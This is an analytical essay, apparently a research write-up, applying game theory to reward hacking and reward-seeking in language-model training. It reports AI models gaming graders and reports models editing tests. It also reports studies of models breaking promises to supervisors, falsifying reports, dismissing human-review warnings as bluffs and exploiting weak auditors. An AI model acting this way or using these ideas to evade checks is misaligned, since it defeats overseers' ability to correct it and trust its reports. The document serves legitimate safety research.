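GRPO's scaling of rewards may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model declines a hard task in one of eight samples and fails in the other seven. The lone refusal then gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone correct program among seven failures, regardless of the size of the reward for declining. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report only one such run.

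Whether the honest outcome is "payoff-dominant" depends on which payoffs are compared. People who call it better usually mean that it better serves what the designer intended, but the payoffs in the table are proxy rewards. Honest work has the higher intended value in all three cases, and by that measure almost any reward hack would seem to show a payoff-dominant outcome losing to a safer one. Honest work earns more proxy reward only in the last case. Strictly, the label doesn't apply to a fixed grader, because payoff dominance compares what every player receives and the grader receives nothing.

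### When a careful check is worth its cost

Some graders change in response to the policy. A developer may pay for more thorough checks or retrain a reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Whether the resulting game is a stag hunt depends on when thorough checking is worthwhile for the developer.

Suppose a developer can choose careful grading, which costs k, or quick grading, which costs nothing. Careful grading accepts good answers that quick grading rejects, which is worth v to the developer, but it doesn't catch the exploit. In each cell below, the first number is the policy's proxy reward and the second is the developer's payoff.

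| | Careful grading | Quick grading |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 1, v − k | 0.1, 0 |
| **Exploit** | 0.7, −k | 0.7, 0 |

If v is larger than k, this is a stag hunt with unequal players. Careful grading recognises honest work, so each is worthwhile only with the other. The exploit with quick grading is also an equilibrium. This second equilibrium is risk-dominant under Harsanyi and Selten's product rule when 0.6k exceeds 0.3(v − k), that is, when the burden of careful grading, k, is more than a third of its value, v.

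A stag hunt between the developer and the policy requires an exploit that survives careful grading. Developers more often pay for thorough checks to catch exploits, and this changes the incentives, because a check is most valuable when the policy is cheating and a waste of money when it is not. Economists call this an inspection game, and the usual examples are tax audits and police patrols.

Agarwal and colleagues model oversight this way, with a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that may inspect its work. Suppose the solver gains 0.5 by cheating but loses 2 if an audit catches it, and the auditor gains 1 for each catch but loses 0.2 for each audit. The solver does better by cheating when the chance of an audit is below 25 per cent, and the auditor does better by auditing when the solver cheats more than 20 per cent of the time. If the solver is always honest, the auditor stops auditing.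 The solver then does better by cheating, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and the threat of audits makes the solver better off being honest.

So no pair of fixed choices is stable. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the solver is honest 80 per cent of the time and the auditor inspects 25 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the auditing rate and leaves the honesty rate at 80 per cent. Risk dominance selects the safer of two or more equilibria, so it does not apply here. Agarwal and colleagues add that learners will not in general settle at this equilibrium.

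They also trained a solver and an auditor together on programming tasks. The auditor could write one test intended to break the solver's program, or decline. Under one fixed set of rewards, correct programs became more common and the auditor's incentive to keep writing tests was too weak. Partway through training, it declined 99.7 per cent of the time and missed most of the solver's mistakes. When a controller kept changing the rewards instead, incorrect submissions fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all samples, partly because the solver declined more often. Each result comes from a single run.

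### Retraining the reward model

Anthropic's early work on its assistants, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is a well-documented case of a responsive grader. The researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models, trained new policies against those models, and repeated the process. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Llama 2 typically did this weekly.

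To test the benefit, the Anthropic researchers trained two policies on the same number of comparisons. One set of comparisons came only from the original data, and the other included responses from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set.

The incentives of the reward model and the policy do not form a stag hunt. A reward model is trained to predict which response people prefer, so it fits the data better when it gives exploits low scores, however common they are. The policy gets more reward from responses that the reward model still scores too highly. This is closer to a pursuit, in which each correction to the reward model removes one exploit and may leave others.

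Retraining the reward model works to varying degrees. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed, but gains faded after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model for clinical counselling on about 15,000 extra pairs aimed at known exploits. A new policy still hacked the retrained model, mostly in different ways.

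In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that restarted from the original model in each round did well. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even though the reward model had changed. This looks like a population stuck in the basin of attraction of the hare equilibrium, but Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, and a policy can't be rewarded for better responses it no longer produces.

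A reward model can have a similar gap in its data. Anthropic's earlier policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For these prompts, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had no examples of thoughtful answers. A better outcome needed both a policy that wrote such answers and data that rewarded them, which is the mutual dependence of a stag hunt. But the gap came from the instructions to the crowdworkers, not from the reward model's response to the policy. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts that called for helpfulness.

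### Opponents and repairs

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the conflict explicit by training one policy to search for exploits and an auditor to tell them from genuine answers. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game can't be a stag hunt, because no outcome is better for both sides than another.

Baldo and colleagues instead used a language model to read samples of the policy's outputs every five training steps and write penalties for behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour wrongly. A penalty lapsed once the sampled outputs no longer triggered it. Some rare habits disappeared within a few steps and their penalties lapsed, but the most common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed. After 200 steps, the policy scored 3.80 on an outside counselling benchmark, compared with 3.37 for one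 trained on the reward model alone.

Developers can also make the repairs themselves. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then began counting invalid calls as failures.

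Another exploit looked more like hunting hare. The model avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Edits would have become much rarer if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Under the original reward, the model chose between a risky edit and a safe question, and it is unknown whether editing would have earned more on average. The developers' response doesn't make this a stag hunt, because they changed the payoffs, while a second hunter can only choose between stag and hare.

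## Does uncertainty about the reward favour the exploit?

Risk dominance plays no role when the grader is fixed, because training averages over the grader's actual behaviour and never has to assume that its two choices are equally likely. However, a well-known theorem derives that assumption from uncertainty about payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) gave two players slightly noisy private information about the payoffs of a game with two choices each. They showed that, as the noise vanishes, reasoning alone leads both players to the risk-dominant choice, without mutations or a long run. The rewards in training are uncertain too, so the theorem could still support the conjecture that risk dominance explains the exploit if it applied to a single policy.

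### Two partners and a noisy signal

In the lecture slides *Global Games*, the economist Yildiz explains the theorem with two partners who each decide whether to invest in a project. A partner who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. A partner who stays out gets 0.

Investing is better whatever the other partner does if θ is above 1, and staying out is better whatever the other partner does if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt in which investing corresponds to hunting the stag. The threshold p* is 1 − θ, so staying out is risk-dominant when θ is below 1/2, even though both partners would gain by investing together. If θ is common knowledge, both partners investing and both staying out are equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1.

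Now suppose that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range. Each partner sees a signal equal to θ plus a private error of up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A partner's best estimate of θ is then the signal itself.

A partner with a signal below 0 stays out, because investing loses money on average even if the other invests. If a partner's signal is exactly 0, the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least an even chance that the other has a negative signal and stays out. Investing would therefore lose at least 0.5 on average. The same reasoning rules out investing at signals slightly above 0, where the risk that the other stays out still outweighs the possible gain. With these errors, it rules out investing at any signal below 0.107.

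Both partners can work this out, so a partner with a signal of 0.107 now faces at least an even chance that the other is below 0.107 and stays out. This rules out investing at any signal up to 0.186. The next two rounds raise the bound to 0.245 and 0.292, and later rounds raise it by smaller steps towards 0.5. The same argument works downwards from 1, above which a partner always invests. That bound falls to 0.893, then 0.814, and eventually approaches 0.5. The only strategy that survives is to invest when the signal is above 0.5 and stay out when it is below.

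The two bounds meet at 1/2 because a partner whose signal is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be on either side of it. The expected payoff from investing is then the signal minus 1/2, which is zero only if the signal is 1/2. A partner at the cut-off therefore actually believes the even odds that the definition of risk dominance assumes about the other player.

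If θ is 0.3, for example, both signals lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Both partners stay out, even though each is certain that investing together would be better than staying out.

### What the proof needs

The elimination cannot start unless each choice is dominant for some possible values of θ. If both partners knew that θ lay between 0.2 and 0.8, no signal would rule out either choice in the first round, so later rounds would not rule out any either.

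The information also has to be mostly private. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution, that each partner's private error has standard deviation σ, and that θ varies around a publicly known forecast with standard deviation τ. Yildiz's condition for a single outcome, whatever the forecast, is

σ / (τ²√(1 + α)) < √(2π), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The right-hand side is about 2.5. With σ = 0.1, the left-hand side is about 0.07 for a vague forecast with τ = 1, but about 8.2 if the forecast is as precise as the private signals. Several equilibria can then survive, because the forecast gives the partners something to coordinate on. Even when only one survives, it need not be the risk-dominant one. If the left-hand side is close to 1, the forecast can put the cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1, however small both kinds of uncertainty are. Yildiz adds that in more general games the outcome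 can depend on the shape of the noise.

Above all, the proof needs at least two players. Each round of elimination uses one partner's beliefs about what the other will do, which depend on what the other thinks the first will do. A lone policy facing a test script has no partner to form such beliefs about. Suppose that honest work yields θ when the script recognises it and θ − 1 when it doesn't, that the exploit yields 0, and that the script fails to recognise honest work 10 per cent of the time, whatever θ is. Honest work then earns θ − 0.1 on average, so a policy that sees θ with noise should work honestly whenever its signal is above 0.1. In the two-player game, a partner with a signal of 0.3 doesn't invest because of what the other might infer, but a policy with that signal should still work honestly because the script's response doesn't depend on predicting the policy's choice. The policy's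 cut-off equals the script's failure rate, so it is 1/2 only if that rate is 1/2.

Uncertainty that leaves the average reward unchanged doesn't help the exploit either, because the update follows the average. The theorem comes closer to applying to the stag hunt between a policy and a developer who chooses how carefully to grade. But both would still need private information about the payoffs, and each would have to act on a guess about the other's guesses, which a policy-gradient update doesn't do.

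### Graders that differ between episodes

A coding model trains in many environments, some with sound tests and some with leaky ones. In the grader table, honest work earned a reward of 1 from a faithful grader and 0.1 from an unfaithful one, while the exploit earned 0.7 from either. Suppose 80 per cent of episodes have a faithful grader.

If nothing in an episode indicates which grader it has, only the average reward across graders matters, and the best policy is to always work honestly, which earns 0.82. A policy that can tell the graders apart earns 0.94 by working honestly for the faithful ones and exploiting the rest, so better information about the grader introduces hacking in a fifth of the episodes.

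When only half the graders are faithful, information has the opposite effect. A policy that cannot tell faithful graders from unfaithful ones exploits them all and earns 0.7, while one that can is honest with the faithful half and earns 0.85 on average. Uncertainty about the grader therefore favours whichever strategy has the higher average reward, which can be honest work or the exploit.

The policy can exploit selectively by using an imperfect cue to the type of grader, such as the layout of the test files. If 80 per cent of graders are faithful, exploiting when the cue indicates an unfaithful grader raises the expected reward once the cue is right more than two thirds of the time.

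Some evidence suggests that models pick up such cues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, showed that the model represented more and less hackable environments differently, and that the difference grew over training. Steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model would need such a distinction to exploit selectively, but the finding doesn't show how often the model worked honestly in less hackable environments and cheated in more hackable ones.

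Varied graders also favour working out what the grader rewards, which is useful almost everywhere, over any single trick. Deleting the tests, for example, works only where the policy can reach them. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on this general strategy.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A model can act on beliefs about its grader, even though the update that trained it involves no beliefs. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide what it does. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking but need not be reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model also need not hack. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer intended, it acts the same as a well-behaved model, which makes reward-seeking hard to measure.

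To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat a chosen claim as true. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test.

An early version of the experiment taught each model only one party's preference. This failed because models generalized the preference to other parties. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader, or because it has generalized the preference to users.

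The final version therefore gave the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents that described these preferences but never how a model had behaved.

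The researchers used three stylistic choices with no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They first checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a particular party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It was less reliable elsewhere, since the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations.

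They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party they set against the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, while two other evaluations gave mixed results.

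The same method also affected honesty. In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
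|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table. The large gap therefore arose mostly because the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty became much more honest. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

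Reward hacking seems to strengthen the trait. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, for comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the reward hacker. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward hacker. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hackers had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

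The o3 result comes from a single training run. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, or be more likely to recall them during longer reasoning, but Højmark and colleagues examined such explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning recipe extensively to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model may reflect a poor set-up.

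Reinforcement learning does seem to change how Olmo models treat tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training. The version with more training was roughly twice as likely to mention that it might be under evaluation. A model can notice a test without trying to please whoever grades it, so both Olmo findings could be right.

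### Following the grader and playing safe

In the experiments with synthetic documents, the grader's preference was never in doubt, so a model that sided with the grader was choosing the option it expected to earn more reward rather than playing safe, as a hare hunter does. The results show that beliefs about a grader can guide behaviour, but not how a model chooses when it is unsure which grader it faces.

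A direct test would teach copies of a model different probabilities that the grader is faithful, then offer each copy a choice between honest work and an exploit, with the payoffs from the grader table. A reward-seeker that maximises expected reward should switch from the exploit to honest work once it puts that probability above two-thirds. If it had no information and treated the two graders as equally likely, it would choose the exploit. The model would then be making the calculation behind risk dominance, and this is the closest that uncertainty comes to reviving the conjecture for a single policy.

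The resemblance is limited, because the effect of further training depends on how often the grader is actually faithful. If it is faithful 80 per cent of the time, training reinforces honest work because it earns more than the exploit, whatever the model believed at first. This happens only if the policy still tries honest work sometimes. The exploit earns 0.7 from either grader, so a model that always exploits gets no evidence that its belief about the grader is wrong.

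*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to testing how models respond to odds. In its prompts, the instructions conflict with a hint about which answer earns reward. A late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did. The researchers then added a line to the prompt stating what percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to this percentage, but it still sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.

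It also sometimes followed the hint when warned that a human would review its reasoning, and in these cases it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff. That looks more like gambling on the reward than hunting hare. But the prompt with the percentage didn't mention a penalty for failing a check, and the model may not have believed the percentage, so the experiment can't show at what odds a model would switch.

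### When the designer is unsure

Designers can also be unsure whether the reward they wrote captures what they want. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. An agent using this method considers other rewards the designer might have meant and avoids actions that would be very bad under some of them.

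Suppose an agent's reward is the amount of disk space it frees. Deleting a folder of old logs earns 10 and asking first earns 1, so an agent that takes the reward literally deletes the folder. But somebody might need the logs, which the designer may not have considered, and deleting them would then be worth −100. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody needs them, deleting is worth −1 on average, so asking is better. If the chance is 1 per cent, deleting is worth 8.9 on average, so an agent that compares averages would delete the folder, while one that guards against the worst case would still ask.

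Asking is the safe option here, but it is not an exploit. It is safe in terms of what the designer might value, while the exploit in the grader table is safe in terms of proxy reward. On the prime-number prompt, the same method favours honest work. The three tests are weak evidence that the designer wanted a function that works only for the inputs 1, 5 and 10. A program that finds every prime is right whether or not the designer wanted that, while a lookup table is right only if they did.

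Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't account for this doubt, because the update uses the grader's score as given. A related approach for language models accounts for some of it by training several reward models and lowering the reward for responses on which they disagree. This reduces the reward for an exploit that only some of the models score highly. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same errors. For example, the gap in Anthropic's early data on sensitive requests would have affected every reward model trained on it.

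## Can a policy face a stag hunt with itself?

A fixed grader makes no choices, and a grader that changes usually works against the exploit, so neither fits the role of second hunter well. But a policy makes many decisions, and the value of one can depend on the others. Suppose two copies of a coding policy each rewrite one of two files without seeing the other's work, and both receive the share of tests that the finished program passes. Two honest rewrites pass every test. Two files full of special cases for the test inputs pass 70 per cent. An honest file and a file of special cases are incompatible, so a program that combines them passes only 10 per cent.

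| | Second file honest | Second file exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **First file honest** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **First file exploits** | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each entry is the reward that both copies receive. If only one copy switches away from either matching pair, the reward drops to 0.1, so both pairs are equilibria. The honest pair has the higher reward. If the exploiting pair were also risk-dominant, the policy would contain the second player that the conjecture requires.

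### Why a shared reward favours the better pair

With a shared reward, the exploiting pair can never be risk-dominant here. Let the reward be a when both decisions are honest, d when both exploit, u when only the first is honest and v when only the second is. Assume that a is greater than d and that u and v are both below d. Starting from the honest pair, switching the first decision costs a − v and switching the second costs a − u. Starting from the exploiting pair, the same switches cost d − u and d − v. Harsanyi and Selten's rule compares the products

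(a − u)(a − v) and (d − u)(d − v).

All four factors are positive, and because a is greater than d, a − u is greater than d − u and a − v is greater than d − v. The first product is therefore always larger, so the pair with the higher reward is also risk-dominant. For the two files, the products are 0.81 and 0.36. If the other file is equally likely to be honest or exploiting, the average reward is 0.55 for an honest file and 0.4 for an exploiting one.

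Hare was the safe choice for the hunters because a hare hunter kept the hare while the partner bore the loss. With a shared reward, that loss reduces the payoff of both decisions. If the two hunters in the running example split their earnings equally, each gets 4 when both hunt stag, 1 when both hunt hare, and 0.5 when they choose differently. The threshold p* falls from 0.75 to 0.125, as it did when Peysakhovich and Lerer's learners weighted both rewards equally.

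The exploit can still trap a pair that starts close to it. In the two-file example, p* is 0.4. In the exact-gradient model with random starts, 32 per cent of pairs end up exploiting. These pairs are stuck at a poor local optimum. Risk dominance does not explain this outcome, because it favours the honest pair.

### Noise favours the higher reward

Economists call a game a potential game if there is a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the idea in 1996. When the players are two decisions that share a reward, that reward is a potential, so any switch that benefits one decision also benefits the other.

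The ordinary stag hunt also has a potential, but it differs from the payoffs. In the running example, the potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. These values match what a hunter loses by deviating alone, which is 1 from stag and 3 from hare. The potential is therefore highest when both hunt hare, even though both would earn more by hunting stag.

Suppose players revise their choices one at a time and pick each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T is the amount of noise. Under this logit rule, a player usually picks the better option, and mistakes are rarer the more payoff they lose. Lawrence Blume showed in 1993 that in a potential game, the long-run share of time spent in each state is then proportional to e^(potential/T). When T is small, both hunters hunt hare nearly all the time, while a policy whose two decisions share a reward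 spends nearly all its time at the highest reward. The theory therefore predicts the reverse of the conjecture for such a policy.

With the two files and T = 0.1, the copies are both honest about 95 per cent of the time and both exploiting about 5 per cent. Halving T raises the honest share to 99.8 per cent, but it also increases the average wait before a pair of exploiting copies becomes honest from about 800 revisions to about 330,000. A training run could end long before the copies reach these long-run shares.

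### A third option changes the result

The proof covers two decisions with two options each. The climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998 to study learners that share a reward, gives each player three options.

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Second chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
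| **First chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pair of As can represent two honest decisions, which earn the most if both are right and risk a disaster otherwise. Early in training, the policy is still trying every option at both decisions. Against a partner that chooses all three options equally often, the first player averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, while the second averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both do best with C, although C can never earn the highest reward.

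The players then move from C to B. Once the second player has settled at C, the first can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by moving to B, and the second can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. Under the replicator equation, a pair that starts with equal shares of all three options follows this route. It stops at a reward of 7, because if one player alone switched from B to A, that would lower the reward by 37.

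Without C, risk dominance would favour A, because the product of the deviation losses is larger when both players choose A (41 × 41 = 1,681) than when both choose B (37 × 37 = 1,369). C steers early learning away from A, even though neither player chooses C in the end. If the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between B and C, the first player does better with A than with C only when the partner chooses A more than about 61 per cent of the time. For the second player, the threshold is about 65 per cent.

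The original payoffs are unlike most training rewards, but rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 leaves the incentives unchanged. Two As then earn 1, two Bs earn 0.90, A with B earns 0, and C earns at least 0.73 whatever the other decision is. The climbing game therefore describes reward hacking only if some option earns most of the maximum reward even when the rest of the work goes wrong. C resembles hare in this respect, and it attracts learners with unreliable partners in the same way. Small logit noise would still favour the pair of As in the very long run, because the reward is shared.

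### Long tasks and unreliable later steps

Most language models produce their answers in order, so a later decision can take an earlier one into account. If the policy can see its honest first file when it writes the second, another honest file earns 1 and an exploit earns 0.1. If the first file contains an exploit, a matching exploit earns 0.7. Once the policy has learned the better second step in each case, an honest start earns 1 and an exploit earns 0.7, so it starts honestly. Earlier in training, when it can't yet follow an honest first file with an honest second one, it may settle on the exploit.

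Suppose an honest start pays 1 only if five later steps all succeed, each with probability x, and otherwise pays nothing. An exploit pays 0.6 straight away. The honest start is better when

x⁵ > 0.6,

which requires x to exceed about 0.90. A policy that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time earns only 0.33 from an honest start. With ten later steps the threshold rises to 0.95, and with fifty it rises to 0.99. Longer tasks make the exploit more attractive for much the same reason that a large group of hunters finds the stag hard to catch if everyone must join.

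If x were fixed, this would be another gamble, with one best choice on each side of the threshold. But training can raise x, and a policy that has mastered every step would earn 1 from honest work. This fits the conjecture's requirement that honest work, at its best, earns more proxy reward than the exploit.

### Skill that grows only with practice

A policy that always exploits never attempts the later steps, so it gets no practice at them. Let h be the share of attempts that begin honestly. A later step's success raises the reward only if the attempt began honestly and the other four steps succeed, so its average benefit is hx⁴. The replicator equation for each part of the policy gives

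dh/dt = r h(1 − h)(x⁵ − 0.6)

dx/dt = h x(1 − x)x⁴,

where r is the speed at which the policy changes its opening choice, relative to the speed at which it improves at the later steps.

Below x = 0.90, honest starts become rarer while the policy gets better at them. If skill passes the threshold while some honest starts remain, both then rise towards 1. If honest starts die out first, skill stalls and the policy keeps exploiting. Both outcomes are stable. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that a policy starting with skill x₀ ends at honest work when its initial honest share exceeds

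1 − e^(−rI),

where I is the integral of (0.6/x⁵ − 1)/(1 − x) from x₀ to the threshold. The table gives the smallest initial honest share that leads to honest work.

| Initial success rate per step | Skill adapts five times as fast (r = 0.2) | Equal speeds (r = 1) | Choice adapts five times as fast (r = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4% | 20% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99% | over 99.99% |

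The final rewards are the same in all nine cases. A policy that initially opens with honest work half the time and gets 80 per cent of steps right settles on honest work if its opening choice and its accuracy adapt equally fast, but on the exploit if its opening choice adapts five times as fast. Quick learning can therefore hurt if the policy learns to avoid difficult work faster than it learns to do it.

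Risk dominance misses this because it depends only on payoffs. We can treat the five later steps as a single player that is either skilled or unskilled. An honest start yields 1 with a skilled finish and 0 with an unskilled one, while the exploit yields 0.6 either way. If one player alone leaves the honest, skilled outcome, the first loses 0.4 or the second loses 1, so the product of the losses is 0.4. For the exploiting, unskilled outcome, the losses are 0.6 and 0, so the product is 0. The rule selects the outcome with the larger product, so it favours honest work however large the exploit's basin is.

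The first player on its own would still prefer the exploit at even odds, because the exploit earns 0.6 and an honest start earns 0.5 on average. This does not establish that the exploit is risk-dominant, because the even-odds comparison identifies the risk-dominant equilibrium only in symmetric games, and this game is not symmetric. The conjecture's intuition about unreliable work is sound here, but the size of the basin depends on the relative speeds of choosing and learning.

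Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* has a simpler model that isolates the effect of skill. Faithful work solves 80 per cent of tasks, hacking always succeeds, and practice changes neither success rate. A policy that rarely hacks at first can learn faithful work for a while, but with exact gradients it eventually moves to hacking, which has the higher reward. With skill feedback, an early preference can become permanent even if it leads to the lower reward.

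The training recipe also affects when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same initial policy reached the point where hacking dominates at very different times under different recipes. A policy with a higher hacking rate before reinforcement learning can also take much longer to reach that point than one with a lower rate. These results fit a model in which both the starting point and learning speeds matter, but the timing alone can't show whether those runs had two stable end states.

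### The physics of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, uses a similar feedback between choice and skill to examine when training produces reward-seeking. Training doesn't have to produce it, since a model could, in the extreme, memorise a good action for every training environment. But the post notes that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in training without anyone deliberately putting it there.

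The model sorts attempts into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let w be the probability of the first kind, S its average reward, and L the average reward of the second. The post calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because the second consists of habits that may work in only one environment. The overall reward is

R = wS + (1 − w)L.

The skill gap is S − L. If w, S and L are each parameterized by their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, following the gradient changes those log-odds at these rates.

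- For w, the rate is w(1 − w)(S − L), so reward-seeking spreads when it earns more than local habits do.
- For S, the rate is βwS(1 − S), so the reward-seeking skill improves only to the extent that the model uses it.
- For L, the rate is γ(1 − w)L(1 − L), so the local skill improves when the model does not use reward-seeking.

The post calls the multipliers β and γ learnabilities. They set how quickly each skill improves with practice. Both skills can eventually reach the maximum reward, whereas in the conjecture one approach has a higher maximum than the other.

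When training begins, w is usually small. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a skill advantage and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough to create one. If the local skill catches up first, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

For example, suppose w starts at 1 per cent, S stays at 0.7, L starts at 0.3 and γ is 1. By the time L reaches 0.7, w has risen only to about 1.01 per cent. So a model can finish with hardly more reward-seeking than it started with, even when reward-seeking has a large initial advantage.

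### Why variety could tip the balance

The post then adds environments that affect one another. Learning to reason about the grader in one environment can make that reasoning more common in others, and both the reward-seeking skill and local skills can transfer too. If the reward-seeking skill transfers much better than local skills, adding environments usually favours reward-seeking. If it transfers about as well as the tendency to seek reward, adding environments favours reward-seeking when reward-seeking already has a skill gap or very high learnability.

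The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In the post's simulations, it rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A rough calculation accounts for the line. In the previous example, suppose the tendency to seek reward transfers perfectly between environments, while local skills don't transfer at all. With N environments, reward-seeking spreads N times as fast, while local skills improve at the same speed as before. Reward-seeking wins once there are about 70 environments, or about 700 if its starting probability is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on such a plot.

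Real environments vary in difficulty and in how closely they resemble each other, so the post also simulates less uniform cases. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and transfer weakens with distance. The simulations draw different starting skills, starting tendencies and learnabilities for each environment, and repeat the draws many times. Two of the three arrangements of environments have four dimensions, one with distant outliers and one without, and the third has 100 dimensions. Reward-seeking still increases with diversity if it has an average skill advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills. The slopes are similar in all three arrangements, but the absolute numbers of environments are not very informative because the post adjusts the scale of each arrangement to make them comparable.

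This quantifies what Højmark and colleagues expect from varied graders. It does not show that diversity favours bad behaviour, since a reward-seeker need not hack. The author adds that a reward-seeker can even behave well in new situations if it considers what a good grader would reward there.

### What the model leaves out

The author calls several assumptions strong and unrealistic. The model adds up transfer between environments linearly, puts every attempt in one of two categories and represents reward-seeking as a single quantity. It also assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help a policy do the same task when it does seek reward. In practice, a policy that learns to program better can probably use that skill either way, and accounting for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The model also assumes training on all environments at once, though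 the author found similar results in some experiments that introduced increasingly difficult environments in sequence.

One commenter proposed a penalty for learning and using each skill. This could favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaces many local ones, or count against it if the general skill is only added on top of them. The same commenter noted that generality can't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic also works across many environments. Another commenter thought that reasoning about reward might help a model find effective strategies, but that more specific motives could make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

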